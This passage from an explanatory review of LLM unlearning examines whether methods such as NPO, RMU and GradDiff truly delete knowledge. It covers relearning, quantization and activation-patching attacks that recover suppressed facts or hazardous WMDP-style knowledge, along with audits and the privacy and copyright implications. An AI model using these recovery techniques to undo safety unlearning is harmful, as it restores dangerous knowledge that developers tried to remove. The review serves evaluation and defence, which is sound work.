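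Ataee and Triantafillou did train on forget-set material, so the models could have learned it again. But three other methods in their study had left the model almost unchanged, and the same training moved those models' scores by less than one point, even though they still got many questions wrong. The training text therefore taught little that was new, and RMU's recovery looks like the return of suppressed knowledge. Three more methods had damaged the model's general abilities, and those models regained at most 1.2 points, much like the collapsed models in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*.

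### Reading the internal states

Probing could in principle show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed without training the unlearned model further, but the results depend heavily on the probe. Dorna and colleagues passed the output of layer 11 in a 16-layer model directly to a word-predicting layer trained on the retain set. Eleven of the twelve measures scored at least 0.99 for robustness, but the probed models performed very poorly on every measure, so the probe can't show that the knowledge is absent. The team judged the test uninformative on TOFU and left it out of the rankings.

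Lee, Kim and Jo found a good deal of knowledge on the same benchmark with a stronger method. They run the original model, which knows the facts, on a question and its answer. At one layer they replace its internal state with the state that a retain model produces for the same text, and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They then do the same with the unlearned model's state. For each layer,

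share erased = fall with the unlearned model's state / fall with the retain model's state

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. If the unlearned model's state still carries the fact, the later layers of the original model can use it, and the probability hardly falls. The final score averages over the layers, giving more weight to those that hold more of the knowledge. As a check, the team scored models that had never seen 10%, 50% or all of the forget set, and got 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

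One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.076. For people's names, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it scored 0.025, so nearly all the knowledge was still there. Other methods removed more. With each method's best settings, UNDIAL scored 0.87, AltPO 0.82, SimNPO 0.74, NPO 0.62 and GradDiff 0.52. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models that had the knowledge from models that didn't, so AltPO and UNDIAL count as having erased it on this test.

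That is the strongest sign so far that a common method can do more than suppress knowledge. But the team chose those settings partly by comparison with a retain model, which developers usually don't have. The score also can't exceed 1, so it can't detect over-unlearning, and the facts tested still come from TOFU.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for a general mark of memorization. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states to distinguish texts the model had memorized, such as a standard software licence, from paraphrases it had not. They then tested the classifier on a text that was not in the classifier's training data. On a small purpose-built model, the classifier still identified the memorized text every time after each of five published unlearning methods was applied.

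This shows that a trace survives, but not that someone could recover the text. When Rupa and Andy erased the trace from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the model kept reciting the text, so the trace and the recitation are at least partly separate. A model with random weights also produced part of the signal, 0.19 against 0.32 after training. They also warn auditors that unlearning can reverse the signal a classifier reads, so that the classifier gets nearly every case wrong. An accuracy near zero may therefore look like erasure even though flipping the answers recovers the information.

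Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited unlearned models in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, with mixed results. They blurred the name in a question with random noise, measured how this changed each layer's activity, and fed the difference back in while the model answered. For a Llama-3-8B model that had unlearned 30 real people by gradient ascent, overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.27 to 0.54. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, it rose from 0.57 to 0.65, less than the 0.78 reached with a prompt demanding obedience. On TOFU, overlap barely changed for NPO, from 0.264 to 0.266 with ten authors and from 0.128 to 0.142 with twenty. Some of the real-person models had hardly forgotten anything before the audit. One scored 0.87, above the original model's 0.79.

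### Methods built to resist relearning

Some researchers now train models directly to resist attempts to undo unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one such method, sharpness-aware minimization. Ordinary NPO leaves the model in a narrow dip of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. To reach a wider dip, the sharpness-aware version repeatedly finds the small change that would undo the most forgetting, then adjusts the weights so that the forgetting would survive it.

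*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that both ordinary and sharpness-aware unlearning methods mainly separate forget-set text from retain-set text along the directions in which the model's internal states vary most, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper's method, MCU, also separates them along directions of small variation, where the changes largely survive relearning.

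*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a method called JensUn and describes its forgetting as "almost irreversible". On Llama-3.2-3B, three scores for remaining knowledge fell from between 71 and 76 to zero, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 59.6 to 58.6. NPO reached 1 on all three but cut the retain-set score from 52.6 to 14.9. JensUn's results are good for forgetting without damage, but these scores were all measured straight after unlearning. GradDiff also reached zero on all three, and in Hu and colleagues' WMDP runs a GradDiff model went from 1.09 to 5.2 after retraining. A zero on the forget set is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge won't return.

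Xu, Yue and colleagues measured recovery and found one case that looks like lasting removal without collapse. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy on Yi-6B fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. In a second run, with milder unlearning, retraining on part of the retain set raised it from 37.8% to 46.9%. Retain-set accuracy was still 7 to 12 points down at the end. More importantly, the retraining data included nothing from the forget set, whereas in the team's main experiments, with other methods, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

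The choice of retraining data can change whether knowledge appears removed or only suppressed. In the TOFU experiments of *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining on forget and retain data together recovered the most knowledge, whichever unlearning method had been used. Some models that seemed robust when the attacker had only retain data recovered most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had forget data. Under this combined attack, a method called FRP had the least knowledge recovery, as measured by Extraction Strength, for every forget set size and both model sizes tested. Its lead was less consistent under the weaker attacks.

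## What unlearning can be relied on for in privacy, copyright and safety

A company usually applies unlearning to a model to meet a requirement, such as a deletion request under privacy law, a copyright claim or its own safety policy. Most of the standard tests show only how the model responds to questions, and some people can do more than ask questions. If the requirement is for the knowledge to be gone, neither the company nor a regulator can safely conclude from these tests that the model meets it.

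### Who can get the knowledge back

If a developer has made a chatbot forget Hsiao Yun-Hwa, suppression could be enough to keep her father's job from an ordinary user, who sees only the answers. But a good benchmark score is weak evidence of even this limited protection. In the position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) at CMU tested unlearned models with coherent English questions on the benchmarks' own topics, without changing the weights. Small changes to the benchmark questions brought back supposedly unlearned information, or made models fail on material they should have kept.

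Thaker and colleagues give two reasons for their criticism of the benchmarks. Benchmarks test the forget set and the retain set separately, while a real question can involve both, such as whether Hsiao is older than a writer the model should remember. Researchers can also fit a method to a fixed list of questions. Thaker and colleagues call the benchmarks "actively misleading in the worst case". The criticism applies to much of the field. Of the 72 papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% used forget and retain questions of this kind, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

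Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, which still lets customers attempt relearning. The company can inspect the training data and reject any file that contains the deleted facts, but this would not have stopped the relearning in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the missing name came back although the new text did not contain it. A safer policy is to repeat the deletion tests on each fine-tuned model and keep a filter in front of it.

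Someone who holds the weights can do all this without anyone checking, and can also quantize the model or read its internal states. People often quantize a model just to fit it on a smaller computer, so they could undo the unlearning by accident. If researchers later find a weakness in the method, the company can't recall the copies.

### Erasure under European law

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Article 12 gives the organisation a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests. Neither article explains what erasing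 something from a model's weights would involve.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or not, are both insignificant. In judging this, authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. They decide case by case from the company's documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists attacks.

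The same unlearned model could meet this standard when people can use it only through an interface, and fail it once its weights are public. Relearning and quantization take few resources, and researchers have published instructions and code for both. An authority would therefore have good reason to count them among the means likely to be used when anyone can download the model, and less reason when nobody outside the company can alter it.

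However, anonymity is a property of the whole model, so fulfilling one person's erasure request doesn't by itself make the model anonymous. Removing Hsiao still leaves information about 199 other writers in the weights. The Irish authority, which requested the opinion, did not ask whether unlearning satisfies Article 17, so a company that has suppressed one person's data can't cite the board's answers as approval.

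Suppression may still have some legal value. A company that trains on personal data without consent can argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the effects on the people concerned, and measures that reduce those effects help its case. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, includes unlearning among these measures, along with techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training. But the EDPB warns against confusing such measures with those the law already requires. Suppression could therefore help justify the training and still be an inadequate response to Hsiao's request.

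The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that authorities can fine a company that trained its model unlawfully, impose temporary limits or order the data erased. Such a company would benefit greatly from real anonymization because, in the EDPB's view, the GDPR would not apply to the later operation of a model if the company can demonstrate that running it involves no personal data.

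### Copyright in the weights

In copyright law, much depends on whether a model's weights contain a copy of the work. Two courts of first instance ruled on this in November 2025. In a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights were reproductions, and that the model's output of those lyrics also infringed. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because the model did not store or reproduce the works. The two cases differed in their facts as well as their reasoning. OpenAI's models returned the lyrics in response to simple prompts, which the Munich court took as evidence that the weights contained them.

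If other courts follow Munich, stopping the output would end that infringement but not the one in the weights. It would also make the copy in the weights harder to prove, since the rights holder could no longer use the model's answers as evidence. Relearning tests might then matter as evidence, because lyrics that return after training on unrelated text must have been in the weights. On the London court's reasoning, a model that never stored the work has no copy to remove, but this is little help to a company whose model has memorized a song.

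### Hazardous knowledge in public weights

Suppression protects least when the knowledge is dangerous and the weights are public. A company that offers a model only through an interface can also filter answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, and an attacker has to get past all of these safeguards as well as the suppression. Publishing the weights removes those other safeguards and gives the attacker unlimited private attempts. A single success may also be enough to cause harm, whereas a privacy measure is still largely effective if it stops most people from learning a fact.

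Relearning might let an attacker who has only a little of the hazardous text recover much of the rest. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, training on a small part of the forget set restored nearly all the accuracy that RMU had removed. Unlearning before release can still deter people with little skill or patience, and methods that resist relearning may make the knowledge even harder to recover. A developer who would consider the original model too dangerous to publish should not publish the unlearned one on the basis of its WMDP score.

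### Auditing a deletion

Dorna and colleagues recommend relearning and quantization tests for final audits before a company deploys a model, not for routine use during development. The tests take extra computing and require access to the weights, which an outside auditor may lack. The team hopes its results will help researchers design measures that are reliable without them. An auditor can calculate Extraction Strength, the best measure so far, from the model's output if the interface lets the auditor supply the beginning of an answer. However, some models that pass it relearn quickly, so it is an imperfect substitute for the tests.

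An individual has even less access than an auditor. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask whether a company can give the person any evidence that it acted on the request. For each answer they compare the original model with the unlearned one:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p₀(token) − log p(token)]

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities before and after unlearning. If G is consistently higher for the deleted answers than for retained ones, the company can show that it changed the model on that person's data in particular. The researchers judged eleven methods on TOFU by this test and by forgetting, retention and resistance to leaks about who was deleted. None met all four criteria, though NPO and UNDIAL failed only on retention.

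Their remedy begins with further training when G does not separate the two groups well. This training pushes G towards 6 on the deleted answers, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average (e⁶ ≈ 403). When a user asks a question, the *original* model drafts an answer, and the system rejects any draft with a high G and tries again. On the largest model tested, the remedy raised the average forgetting and retention scores from about 0.75 to 0.90.

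This is weak evidence of deletion, because G measures how far the old answer's probability has fallen, and suppression also lowers that probability. The second part also keeps using the original model, which retains everything it learned about Hsiao, so the result is an output filter. An authority that wanted the data removed from the weights would have to reject it.

### Choosing what to forget

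TOFU supplies the twenty question-answer pairs about Hsiao, but a real person seldom knows which documents a company trained on, and the company may not know which of them matter. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, using 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They wanted models to stop reciting a work but still know facts about it.

Song lyrics turn up in unexpected places. For "Never Gonna Give You Up", the team found matching text in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Sequences of five words from the collection covered 94.2% of the song, and sequences of 25 words covered 56.4%. Elsewhere on the web, its lyrics appear in a Python file, an answer on a programming forum and a restaurant review about a sandwich. About a fifth of the text of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" was already in a collection compiled before the song's release,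 because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues then tried to make six models forget 50 works each. They built the forget sets with an ordinary text search, unlearned them with SimNPO, and counted the passages each model could still complete with a probability of at least 0.001. The count fell by an average of 21.4% for the works selected for removal and 23.4% for other works. When the forget set came from a search of a different collection, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16.7% of the passages from the selected works and 54.0% of those from other works. Training directly on the evaluation passages instead removed the selected text almost completely, but the damage to other works remained and some models lost general abilities.

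These results are for songs and books, which people quote far more often than a private person's biography. Text about someone with one Wikipedia article should be easier to find. But that person still depends on the company to search for copies, and TOFU scores don't measure how well it searched.

A deletion request may itself be sensitive, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlearning can reveal what a developer deleted.

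### What the word promises

Dorna and colleagues expect robust unlearning to become "a cornerstone of ethical, privacy-preserving machine learning". They imagine self-driving cars that don't retain outdated or hazardous driving data, and assistants whose memory users control. But their own tests show that most current methods are far from robust. In their limitations, they cite the CMU position paper and accept that current benchmarks may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice.

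In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) think the term is misleading and want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely defined forget set, judged against a model retrained without that set. They would classify NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to answer "I don't know" as refusal. One of their examples is a model trained on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission. If the model refuses the original problems, it will pass an unlearning test on those problems. But it may still solve many others because of what it learned from the solutions, and a model retrained without them might not.

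Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, but they use "untraining" for what Yoon and colleagues call "unlearning". Let A(D) be the model that results from training on data D, S the forget set, and S_full all the training examples of the same concept or behaviour. In their terms, *untraining* aims for A(D without S), and *unlearning* aims for A(D without S_full).

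The distinction is more useful than the names. Even perfectly untraining a model on a few virology papers would leave whatever it learned about virology from other sources, so untraining can't make a model safe. Triantafillou and colleagues place privacy requests under untraining. That fits a request to remove a particular document, but Article 17 concerns personal data about someone, wherever it occurs. If Hsiao also appears in a cousin's blog, removing her article alone isn't enough. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every relevant example, which brings back the problem of finding them all. A contract or court order that requires a company to "unlearn" something should therefore state which data it covers and what model the result should match.

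### Replaying the training

Exact unlearning would avoid the doubts about suppression. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) achieves it by keeping a detailed record of training, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. After a deletion request, the system loads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the deleted examples first appeared. It then repeats the rest of the training from a data store without those examples, using blank entries with zero weight in their places so that everything else stays the same.

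The results matched, bit for bit, a separate run with the deleted examples set to zero weight. For Pythia-2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 parameters agreed. Deleting the examples and closing up the gaps gave different parameters, so "the model trained without the data" is ambiguous unless one specifies how to rerun the training.

The main obstacle is cost. If a request affects m examples scattered at random through one pass over the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about

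m / (m + 1)

If training has to be repeated from the first deleted example onward, and the data is in random order, a single pass requires repeating half the training on average to delete one example and 95% to delete 20. In five passes over TOFU, the first question-answer pair about Hsiao comes up after about 190 of 20,000 steps, so deleting the Hsiao pairs means repeating 99% of the training. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, deleting a random 5% of the training data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

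Since a large request takes little more computation than a small one, a company can sensibly collect requests and replay the training once, if the GDPR's deadline allows the wait. The company must also have kept records from the start of training, so the method can't help with models already in use. The records for Pythia-2.8B take up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But Abdullah X tested runs of under an hour on single processors, and exact repetition is harder across the thousands of processors used to train a large model.

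The Llama-3.2-1B experiment, which deleted 20 TOFU authors, also shows that a standard test can be misleading. The exactly replayed model clearly failed on forget quality, with a score of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. The published retain model used for comparison came from a different training run, so the test detected differences unrelated to deletion. (The original model scored about the same, and may have learned little about the authors to begin with.) An auditor who relied on forget quality would have failed a model from which the data was certainly absent. Inspecting the weights alone can't establish what a model was trained on either, but an auditor can check the procedure and its records.

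### Subtracting what a checkpoint learned

A cheaper method also starts from an old checkpoint but gives up exactness. In Model State Arithmetic (MSA), Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint with weights θ₀ from before the model saw the forget set. They train it briefly on the forget set to get θ₁, and treat the change, θ₁ − θ₀, as an estimate of what that data did to the final model, θ_D. They make a second estimate, θ₂ − θ₀, with a sample of the retain set, and combine them:

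θ_unlearned = θ_D − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

The constants α and β set the size of each correction. The computation required grows with the size of the forget set, not the whole training set.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on the 20-author TOFU task with OLMo-2-7B, a model with public checkpoints. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the learned answer, the retain model's answer or a wrong one. The table gives the shares of questions on which the model avoided the learned answer, matched the retain model, and kept what it knew about other authors.

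| Method | Avoids learned answer | Matches retain model | Keeps other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| MSA, checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

RMU does best on two of the three measures, but it often refuses to answer questions about the deleted authors, which a retain model would not do. MSA comes closer to a retain model, but gives matching answers on fewer than half the questions. Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable, because a second retain model might also invent different answers.

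MSA did better at undoing misinformation. False documents about well-known people and things had cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. MSA restored it to 64.0%, while the next-best method reached 49.2%.

In the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise 'Undo Button' for AI Memory*, co-author Soheil Feizi says the checkpoints let the team identify "exactly" how data altered the model and reverse the change. The paper describes the change only as an estimate. None of these scores comes from a relearning or quantization test, so they can't show whether the knowledge was removed from the weights.

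The checkpoint must also come from before the model saw the data. In another experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on 20 million tokens of web text. Forget quality was 0.70 with a checkpoint from before TOFU and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ with one from between the two stages. A company can probably find a clean checkpoint for a customer file it added late in training, but there may be none for a song whose words are scattered throughout the training set.
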